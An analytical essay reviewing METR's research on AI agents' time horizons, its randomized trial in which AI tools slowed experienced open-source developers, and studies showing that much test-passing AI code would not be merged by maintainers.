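Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate because of Hamilton's result. In a Weibull curve, the parameter κ (kappa) equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is less than 1 if the rate declines. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and that this decline is even greater for people.

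If an agent's failure rate fell as it worked, an agent that got through the first week of a month-long project would have better odds in the second. But Zhao showed in November 2026 that horizon curves can't establish such a decline, because they compare different tasks of different lengths, and a falling failure rate is only one possible explanation for their shape.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The failure rate stays constant during each task. The agent succeeds on 59% of one-hour tasks, 47% of two-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same failure rate, set to match the one-hour figure, success would fall to 35% at two hours and 12% at four. Success falls more slowly in the mixed case because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early and keeps succeeding at the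 easy ones. The overall curve therefore looks as if the agent grows more reliable during a task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao proved that a logistic horizon curve is compatible with falling, constant or rising failure rates within tasks whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 meets that condition, since its published 80% horizon of 25 minutes is 18% of its 50% horizon of 137 minutes. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the three possibilities, because all of them can produce exactly the same curve.

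Repeated runs can help to show whether a model's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does. If the rate falls during a task, the single task that matches the two runs is longer than two hours, and if it rises, that task is shorter. For GPT-5 on TH1.1, Zhao's estimate of the matching length works out at about 83 minutes, with a 95% interval of 72 to 102. That points to a rising failure rate, whereas Ord had concluded that the rate falls.

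Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate across the models. On the 2025 suite, the results for all five leading models counted against a falling or constant rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. On the larger suite, that finding disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks with human times from actual baseliners. The finding also assumes that short and long tasks have the same spread of difficulty, and that a long task is a longer stretch of the same process. To settle the matter, researchers would need to test agents on several lengths of the same task.

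This removes one reason for optimism about agents on very long projects, since they may not become more dependable once a project is well under way. It doesn't change the measured success rates, and 99% horizons remain uncertain whichever explanation is correct.

### Has the gap widened since GPT-5?

In February 2026, METR published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 of 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 63 minutes at 80%. That is a 14-fold gap, compared with 5.5-fold for GPT-5 and four-fold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Part of the gap came from the fitting mistake, and correcting it reduced the 50% horizon to about 12 hours.

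METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed the estimates for individual models, so comparing models on the same suite is safer. The table lists models in order of release, with the 50% horizons and slopes that Zhao fitted to the public TH1.1 data. Zhao's estimates differ somewhat from METR's own. The 80% horizons are calculated from Zhao's fits.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
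| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 42 minutes | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 hours | 55 minutes | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.6 hours | 68 minutes | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 52 minutes | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | 129 minutes | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | 68 minutes | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | 63 minutes | 7.4 |

At face value, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened. Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but the same 80% horizon. Still, the 80% horizon has grown fast. It tripled in the roughly four months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, while the 50% horizon grew 4.3-fold.

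I would not put much weight on the widening, though.

METR predicted held-out results better when it fitted one slope shared by all the AIs than when it fitted a separate slope for each. A shared slope makes the ratio between 50% and 80% horizons the same for every AI, so this result suggests that much of the variation in the table is noise.

A few failures on very easy tasks can also make a model's success curve much flatter. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The ratio between the two horizons fell to a little over four. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* had suggested that failures on tasks of less than a minute were lowering Opus 4.5's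 80% horizon too.

METR reports that fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. However, the newest models' 80% horizons have the advantage of falling at task lengths where the suite still has plenty of tasks. Capping all human times at eight hours cut recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15% but had less effect on 80% horizons.

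Researchers also disagree about what an 80% horizon should mean. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss distinguished a task of typical difficulty for its length from one picked at random from tasks of that length. Some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, and they pull down the average success rate. Moss estimated that the best model's 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 or 6 minutes for random ones, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes.

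Someone who hands over work without selecting it should care about how well a model does on a random task. But Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's curve already includes the hard tasks, because it uses every task of a given length. Barry's own statistical model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Moss withdrew the claim that METR measures typical tasks, but the size of the correct adjustment remains unsettled.

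### Does every doubling mean the same improvement?

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AIs identifies a problem with METR's method that applies at any success threshold. The method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the relationship, using one flexible curve for all the AIs. That curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same gain in ability.

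Nguyen and Fithian's models beat the shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods' curves nearly coincided for the strongest AIs. The correction therefore affects the earlier part of the trend more than the latest horizons. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than the current ones could bring new flat or steep stretches.

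They also calculated an ability score for each AI. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its units don't quite correspond to minutes of human work.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any scale of AI ability has equal units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that an extra benchmark point or an extra hour of horizon always represents the same improvement in ability. METR put the 50% horizon at 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the 50% horizon, that update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. Measured by the 80% horizon, the same update would be only 40% as large as all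 earlier progress.

Lewis shows that the exponential curve also depends on the choice of units. Each gain of about 6 percentage points in the share of METR's tasks solved corresponds to one doubling of the horizon, so steady progress in scores looks like exponential growth when plotted in hours. Lewis suggests this is because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them.

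One reply is that hours are a natural unit, since employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis thinks this helps only a little, because doing eight-hour tasks is different from doing a day's work, and economic effects have followed horizons only loosely.

If Lewis is right, the claim that "AI capability is growing exponentially" has no clear meaning, but the growth of the horizon is still an empirical finding. People can still rank models and forecast when the horizon will reach a month, since neither requires measuring capability in equal units. The steepness of the curve does not show whether a one-month horizon would be enough to automate AI research.

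The apparent acceleration in 2024 is more open to doubt, because the leading models were then moving from METR's single-step tasks to the longer HCAST tasks. Lewis argues that HCAST tasks may separate models more sharply, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Steady progress would then look faster once models reached those tasks. But the steeper slope could still be the better guide to month-long work, which probably resembles HCAST tasks more than tasks that take a few seconds.

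## The randomized trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers

In early 2025 programmers mostly used AI as an assistant. METR ran its randomized trial to find out how much time this saved them, which a time horizon does not measure. If AI tools were already making skilled engineers much faster, they might be speeding up AI research too. Time magazine reported that David Rein had doubted the trial was worth running because he thought it would obviously find a significant speed-up.

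### How the trial worked

Becker and colleagues looked for participants among METR's contacts, on programming forums and in the contributor lists of popular open-source projects. Fifty-one developers filled in an interest form, and the results cover 16 of them. Most had worked as software engineers for over a decade. On average they had made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to the project they worked on during the trial. The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell.

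Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs and new features, and split up larger jobs so that most pieces would take no more than two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take them with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each issue to be done with AI or without it. Defining the tasks in advance matters because AI can make code longer or lead people to divide one job into several, which would look like extra productivity in a study that counts lines of code or finished jobs.

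When METR allowed AI, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and coding agent, and they usually used the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for most of the subscriptions and trained each developer in a half-hour call. When METR did not allow AI, the developers could not use any generative tools, including AI autocomplete, but they could still use search engines.

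METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished issue because this might have encouraged them to split their work into more issues or lower their standards. The developers separately reported how long they actively worked before submitting a pull request (a proposed change for others on the project to review) and how long they spent on corrections after the review. They did not count the days spent waiting for a reviewer. Most developers also recorded their screens.

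They finished 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε

T is the time an issue took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation left over. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1.

The regression includes the developers' forecasts because random assignment can still give one group harder tasks. The AI-allowed issues were slightly harder here, since developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI and the others 106. Before any correction, the AI-allowed issues took 34% longer on average. Dividing out the difference in forecasts reduces this to about 22%, and the regression, which also gives less weight to a few very long tasks, reduces it to 19%.

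### The slowdown and the speed-up that developers felt

The 95% confidence interval around the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI. The developers had forecast a 24% time saving, and afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20%. The outside experts were further off, although METR had given them a detailed description of the trial and paid them more for accurate answers. The 34 economists forecast an average saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists forecast 38%.

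The trial's results support METR's view that the gap between perceived and measured speed is a more robust finding than the slowdown itself. On the regression's logarithmic scale, the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.08. The measured effect is 2.2 standard errors from zero. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least that far from zero in roughly one trial in 35. The measured effect is five standard errors from the 20% time saving the developers believed they had achieved, and more than eight from the experts' forecasts.

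Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, thought the statistics were no better or worse than in other quantitative social science, and concluded that even expert developers aren't great at predicting how long tasks take. That conclusion is broader than the data support. The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times in both conditions. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since there was no slowdown on the issues where they had forecast that it would save a third or more of their time. Their main mistake was about the average effect of AI.

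Nobody has established why the developers misjudged their speed. Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, said in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that their work does not fully answer the question. Philipp Burckhardt, a participant who had estimated his own speed-up at 20% to 30%, suggests in *Using AI in the development of stdlib* that the cause is memory. He writes that watching an agent build a working tool in seconds is memorable, while the time lost to correcting its mistakes is spread over many dull moments.

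The developers may also have confused ease with speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. The maintainer of one project, jsdom, enjoyed making a game of getting the agent to write repetitive code with as little help as possible, but he doubted that it was faster. Developers could reasonably value a tool like this even if it saved them no time.

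The estimate of a 20% saving came from a single survey question about the whole trial, asked in exit interviews up to six weeks after a developer's last issue. It reflects a general impression rather than a judgement about each task. Surveys that ask engineers how much AI speeds them up collect the same sort of impression, so reports of large speed-ups from staff at an AI company are weak evidence that its research has accelerated, unless someone has also measured the work.

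### Where the time went

METR had people label what the developer was doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. Becker and colleagues excluded faulty recordings and issues where the developer had cheated or reported a very different time, which left usable labels for 74 issues.

With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. But they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for the AI, as well as some time writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often.

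If an issue takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, the developer would spend about 11 minutes reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 5 waiting for it, which together nearly equal the 19 minutes lost. The time saved on writing and searching was apparently less than the time added by prompting and extra idling. These figures are approximate, because METR labelled the shorter recordings first and longer tasks may have gone differently.

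The maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, asked Cursor's agent to write a large number of tests for known bugs. He had expected the job to take an hour, but it took 4 hours 20 minutes. Although the neighbouring folders were full of examples, the agent left out the customary link to the bug report and invented new cases instead of reproducing the reported ones. He improved the prompt until he was getting three or four good tests in a row, but the agent would eventually go wrong again and he had to start a new session.

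It might have taken even longer by hand. He also misjudged how long some issues would take him without AI, including one that took 90 minutes instead of 60. He concluded that only the average over many tasks could show AI's effect.

### Which explanations the data support

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and the evidence was unclear for the other ten. These findings are tentative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

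Developers' familiarity with the code is one of the best-supported explanations for the slowdown. Before METR assigned the issues, the developers rated their experience with each type of task and how much they would need to look up. The slowdown was greater on tasks where they had more experience and needed to look up less. These ratings exist only for the second half of the issues, but the developers' comments fit the pattern. One who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project) thought he would have needed three more hours without AI. Another said the agent could not do better than him in a specialised part of the code that he maintained.

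The evidence on whether the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown comes mainly from the developers' comments. They described agents that made stray edits elsewhere in the code or failed on very large files. Becker and colleagues also point out that earlier trials used much smaller programs and found speed-ups, but those trials differed in many other ways.

There is better evidence that the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% often made major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before deleting everything and doing it himself.

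A related problem is that developers rely on knowledge nobody has written down. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because an unusual case of backward compatibility depended on it, and he found such knowledge very hard to explain to a model. Burckhardt similarly complains that an agent begins each session without the understanding of the whole system that a maintainer has built up over years.

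High quality standards probably contributed to the slowdown too, though Becker and colleagues do not list them as a separate cause. Three quarters of the developers read every line of AI-written code, which makes sense if a reviewer will reject sloppy work. But the projects in the trial generally had high standards, so the data can't show how much faster the developers would have been on a project with low standards.

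Over-optimism is a different kind of explanation because it affects when developers use AI, not how well the AI works. Developers could stop using AI when they noticed it slowing them down, so those who cared only about speed and judged it correctly would have lost almost no time. They weren't slowed down on the issues where they had forecast the largest time savings, which suggests they could have avoided much of the loss by using AI only on those. If so, the 19% slowdown partly reflects poor choices about when to use the tools, and those choices could improve even if the tools did not.

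### Is the slowdown an artefact of the trial?

Sixteen developers is a small sample, but each worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between them can't easily explain the result. Burckhardt lists the small sample among the obvious criticisms but accepts the finding because of this design. Becker and colleagues also repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Change to the analysis | Slowdown |
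| --- | --- |
| None (main result) | 19% |
| Leave out 25 early issues that METR had randomized differently | 20% |
| Keep only developers who left no assigned issue unfinished | 21% |
| Keep only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Use the length of the screen recordings instead of reported times | 25% |
| Add an hour to unreviewed issues in one condition only | 14% or 23%, depending on the condition |

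These checks make a simple error in the analysis unlikely. But they all use the same 16 developers, so they don't show whether another 16 would also have been slower. When Becker and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the developers as well as the issues, the confidence interval became somewhat wider. The original interval begins at 2%, so it would need to widen only a little to include zero.

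#### Experience with Cursor

The programmer Simon Willison thought Becker and colleagues had mainly measured a learning curve, because 56% of the developers had never used Cursor. *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, a LessWrong post about the trial, called inexperience by far the strongest counterargument.

The data give limited support to the idea that developers slowed down because they were new to Cursor. Those who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't, and leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed issues made little difference. There was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The jsdom maintainer, who was new to agents, thought the short training was plenty. A commenter on the LessWrong post who had advised METR on the statistics said that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor by the end. But the developers had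 also misjudged how AI affected their speed, so these ratings are weak evidence.

The benefits might come only after hundreds of hours of use. The paper originally reported that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was roughly 25% faster with AI, and Willison cited this in support of his theory. A second developer, who had been slower with AI, later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. With both developers included, the estimate for experienced users is close to zero, but two people are too few to settle the question.

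Quentin Anthony had the largest speedup, taking 38% less time with AI. In The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), he attributes the others' slowdown to how they used the tools, saying they kept going because the model always seemed close to a solution. He recommends limiting the time spent on a model, starting new chats often and choosing different models for different jobs. This advice is sensible, but with only about 15 issues per developer, the best result out of 16 would probably look impressive even if all the developers were equally skilled.

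Rush also suggested in his reply to Willison that people who have used AI for years may get worse at working without it. A trial with such people could find a large speed-up because their unaided work had become slower, even if they worked no faster with AI than they did before they started using it.

#### The choice of issues and of people

The developers chose their issues before the random assignment, so their choices can't have made one condition systematically harder, but they do limit what the result applies to. Developers described the issues as ordinary but on the small side, and the trial left out design discussions and reviewing other people's code. Small, clearly defined tasks should suit AI, but they also suit an expert who knows the code, so it is hard to say whether they made the measured slowdown larger or smaller.

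Developers could still drop an issue after learning whether they could use AI on it. They deliberately dropped 24, most often because the work turned out to be too hard, and told METR that the ban on AI was not the reason. They also chose the order of their work. METR could not rule out that they did the issues without AI when they had more energy, which would have made AI look worse than it was.

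The developers most attached to AI may have declined to take part, since participants had to do half of the work without it. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he would be unlikely to join another such trial. The same selection effect later undermined METR's repeat study.

#### Effort and ways of working

The developers knew which condition they were in, which may have changed how they behaved. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that hourly pay tempted them to relax while the AI ran. The extra idle time fits this explanation, but they were paid the same hourly rate without AI, and being recorded kept the jsdom maintainer from getting distracted in either condition.

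AI may also have led developers to do more than the issue required. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16) and might only mean that the code was wordier. Developers who thought AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

Overuse of AI is harder to dismiss as a cause of the slowdown. Burckhardt admits he was overeager to use AI on every issue he could, partly because he wanted to learn Cursor. The estimated slowdown was larger for developers who said they had experimented with AI or used it as much as possible than for those who said they had used it as normal. That difference is too uncertain to be strong evidence, but some of the 19% slowdown may have come from developers trying harder to use AI than they would at work.

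Burckhardt's main objection is that recording the screen and timing one issue at a time forced him to sit and watch the agent. He has since switched to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which he leaves running while he does something else. Waiting took up only 4% of the time with AI, though, so eliminating it would reduce the slowdown from 19% to about 14%. A larger gain would have to come from running several agents at once, which the jsdom maintainer would now prefer to do but the trial did not test.

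### Why earlier trials had found speed-ups

METR's result was unexpected partly because nearly all earlier studies had found that AI helped. Most of those studies tested tools weaker than GPT-4, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reported the best-known result. Programmers had to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the user types, were 56% faster. They wrote the server from scratch as a standard exercise, and Becker and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included many similar programs. In 2024 Paradis and colleagues found a smaller speed-up of 21% in a trial inside a company, again on an artificial task. The participants in these two trials did not have years of experience with the code.

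But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because three other studies of experienced developers doing their normal work found gains of 26% to 55%. Those studies measured output in pull requests, commits or lines of code, all of which can rise without more work getting done. In the comparison by Becker and colleagues, only METR's study combined newer models with real tasks, expert developers and an outcome fixed in advance.

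It is hard to say which of these differences reversed the result. But older models had sped people up on a small new program, while the better models of 2025 slowed experts down in large old ones, so the setting evidently mattered more than the quality of the model in this comparison. This counts against inferring a research speed-up from benchmark scores, and also against applying the 19% slowdown to all programming.

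### What METR did not claim

Becker and colleagues list in a table several conclusions that their evidence does not support. The study does not show that AI fails to speed up most software developers, because they do not claim that their 16 developers are typical. Nor does it show that nobody could get a speed-up from the same models in the same setting, because Cursor used relatively little computation per request, and generating many solutions and picking the best might have worked better. They also caution against concluding that these developers were slower on every task.

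METR expected people to ignore such limits. In its essay on presenting the trial, METR wrote that it had considered giving the main chart a neutral title, or one about developers overestimating their speed-up. It chose to state the slowdown because it trusted the measurement and did not want to play down a result that conflicted with its own staff's views. It added details about the developers and their projects to the title and subtitle because many people would see only the chart.

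Some headlines kept a qualification, such as Reuters's report that AI slows down "some experienced software developers", but others dropped it. The "you" in IT Brew's *AI coding tools might actually be slowing you down* (2025) includes beginners and people writing small programs from scratch, for whom METR expected AI to be more useful. ITPro's *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?* said the tools were "actually slowing developers down". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting.

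Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, was more careful than the headlines. He writes in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* that the finding is "a serious blow" to generative AI's main commercial use only if it is general and other researchers can replicate it, and he quotes METR's caveats. He is right to require both, and a single trial of 16 maintainers could not establish either. The developers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more likely than the slowdown to carry over to other settings, although that too needs testing on people who use AI differently.

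## Code that passes tests but cannot be merged

METR considered three ways to reconcile the slowdown with the same models' high benchmark scores. The trial might understate what AI can do, the benchmarks might overstate it, or both might be accurate about different settings. Becker and colleagues allowed that the trial might have understated what AI can do. In its essay on presenting the trial, METR gave a reason to think that both results could be accurate. Many people had taken the March 2025 horizons to apply to all tasks, but METR was comfortable making claims only about software tasks that a program can score.

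METR then judged the same code in two ways to test how much the scoring method matters. Algorithmic scoring checks whether the code passes automatic tests, and holistic scoring checks whether someone responsible for the project would merge it, that is, add it to the project's main version.

### Eighteen issues from the trial's projects

METR's August 2025 study used the 18 issues on which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. Each issue had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR gave the agent the project as it stood before the fix, with the necessary software already installed, but hid the maintainers' tests. It excluded runs in which the agent found the human solution on GitHub.

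The 38% has a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's reviewers examined one submission for each of 15 issues. Four of these submissions had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was good enough to merge as it stood.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
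| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from core functionality, the submissions that passed had roughly as many problems as those that failed. Every submission had at least three of the five types of problem, and three submissions had all five.

One stdlib issue asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, but it included unnecessary input checks, recreated a calculation that the project already had a function for, and lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. A Hypothesis submission that failed two of its tests needed only 20 minutes, because the code was otherwise tidy.

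METR did not ask the agent to document its new code, which may explain some of the defects. It did tell the agent to run the project's formatting checks, but about three quarters of the submissions still had formatting, style or typing errors.

Finding no mergeable submissions among 15 is also compatible with a true share well above zero. If the share were 18%, METR would still have had a 5% chance of finding none. (METR's first chart showed a zero-width confidence interval for this result, and METR replaced the chart the next day.) The evidence about code that passes tests is weaker, because it comes from only four submissions. Even if half of all such code were mergeable, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four submissions were rejected.

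METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The maintainers averaged 1.3 hours (78 minutes) for the whole job. At face value, these figures suggest a speed-up, since repairing a draft takes 36 minutes less than doing the whole job, which leaves that time for prompting, waiting and working out what the draft does.

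The trial found a slowdown instead, so either those other activities take a long time or the repair estimates are too low. METR calls the estimates very rough. Its reviewers were not the maintainers, and they could compare the code against the human solution, which developers in the trial did not have. The study gives a plausible reason why a capable agent might save little time, but it does not explain the whole 19% slowdown.

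METR also warned that it had used a basic agent and done little to improve its prompts. Showing the agent good examples from each project might have helped. Stdlib and Hypothesis have hundreds of contributors and strict rules, while many software projects have looser standards. METR chose only issues with plenty of tests, so the tasks may have been clearer than usual.

### Would maintainers merge SWE-bench solutions?

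A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *METR Research Update* thought the study might have large implications for the time-horizon work, but warned against taking such small numbers literally and wanted someone to repeat the experiment with a different model. Seven months later, METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a larger study with five models.

This time METR had four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues. It didn't tell them which changes came from an AI. The main analysis counted any change that failed the automatic tests as rejected.

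Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 50%.

After this adjustment, the automatic scores averaged 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR got similar results when it counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

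METR favoured the AI by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, but it also put the AI at a disadvantage by giving the agents only one attempt, whereas people normally revise their code after a review. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes from their own projects and accepted them more readily, which would make the 68% too high and the AI's adjusted scores too low. METR therefore claims only that a SWE-bench score overstates how much mergeable code the models produce without feedback, not that they are incapable of writing it.

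The tasks were much smaller than in the August study. Human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500, so the two studies' acceptance rates are not comparable. Even so, maintainers turned down many very short changes.

The reasons for rejection changed as the models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of mergeable changes barely rose, but many more of the failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. Some models have therefore been getting better at it, even though the tests in SWE-bench do not measure it.

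METR also converted both kinds of score into 50% horizons.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR estimates that the tests overstate Sonnet 4.5's horizon by roughly a factor of seven. These horizons are not comparable with those from METR's own suite, because the human times are guesses by SWE-bench's annotators. Low horizons are particularly uncertain. Kwa and colleagues, using the same guesses, assigned 3.9 minutes to the shortest group of tasks, so a two-minute horizon is below the range of the data. The horizons based on maintainers' decisions also appear to make no allowance for the human-written changes that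 maintainers rejected. If so, they exaggerate the drop from the test-based horizons.

METR is confident that the maintainers' standard lowers the horizon but not that it slows the horizon's growth. Adjusted merge rates rose more slowly than automatic scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the automatic score. The confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, which METR says is too wide to take seriously.

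METR thought the merge study's results made the slowdown in its trial "slightly less surprising". When the trial began, the best models could pass the tests on 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues, and someone who read that as the share of real issues the models could finish would have expected a large speed-up. The acceptance rates are of little use for judging today's agents because the newest model in the merge study, Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025.

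### Can better tests close the gap?

Part of the gap comes from weak tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes code that the tests never run from code that they run without catching wrong behaviour. It generates tests for the code that was never run, then writes plausible but wrong solutions that pass the existing tests and adds new tests to reject them. This makes a benchmark stricter about whether code works, but not about whether it is documented or easy to maintain.

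*SWE-Gate* (2026) extends automatic scoring to some of those other standards. Each task has a bug to fix and an additional engineering requirement that a reviewer might impose, each with its own test. Each task also has a sample solution that fixes the bug but breaks the requirement, which shows that the requirement doesn't merely restate the bug report.

METR noted in January 2026 that AI companies can train models on any task a program can grade, and that they already do so extensively. METR considers it hard to build a benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world performance at all, because it would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. Better tests should therefore help close the gap for the standards they cover, but models may keep lagging on work that nobody has learned to score. In its August study, METR suggested that language models might be able to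 judge such work well enough for companies to train on it. If so, the gap is less likely to be a lasting barrier.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject other valid ones. METR checked for this by showing maintainers 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the automatic tests. It found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. The sample was not random, but such errors seem too rare to offset the gap.

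In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified for its most advanced models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen material from it in training. Contamination is a good reason to distrust the automatic scores, but it doesn't explain well the gap between those scores and the maintainers' judgments, because a model that had memorised the human solution should have done well with the maintainers too.

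### Sixteen kinds of messiness

Benchmarks are tidier than real work in more ways than scoring. In their March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors, features of real work that they expected to make tasks harder for AI. Two contractors and a researcher recorded which factors each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and a task's messiness score is the number of factors it has. The table describes seven of the factors.

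| Factor | When a task has it |
| --- | --- |
| Limited resource | The agent must ration something it can't replace, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak professional would be somewhat likely to do permanent damage early on |
| Changing environment | Conditions change in important ways even if the agent does nothing |
| Unclear causes | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions produced a result |
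| Unstated requirements | Work can meet every stated condition and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| No way to check | The agent has no ready means of testing its answer before submitting it |
| Real-time coordination | The agent must work with others or manage several processes at once |

A task can have unstated requirements. If the task is to train a small, accurate language model, one that takes a minute to produce each fragment of a word might meet the accuracy target, but nobody would want to use it. Causes can also be unclear. If an agent is trying to speed up a computer network that sometimes crashes for unrelated reasons, and it sees a crash after changing a setting, it can't easily tell whether the change caused the crash.

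The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after allowing for length. The relationship can't be linear over the whole scale, because if the success rate is 50% at the average score, a straight line would reach zero at a score of about 9.

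Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they chose factors partly because they thought current models would struggle with them. The factors may therefore predict less well for much older or newer models.

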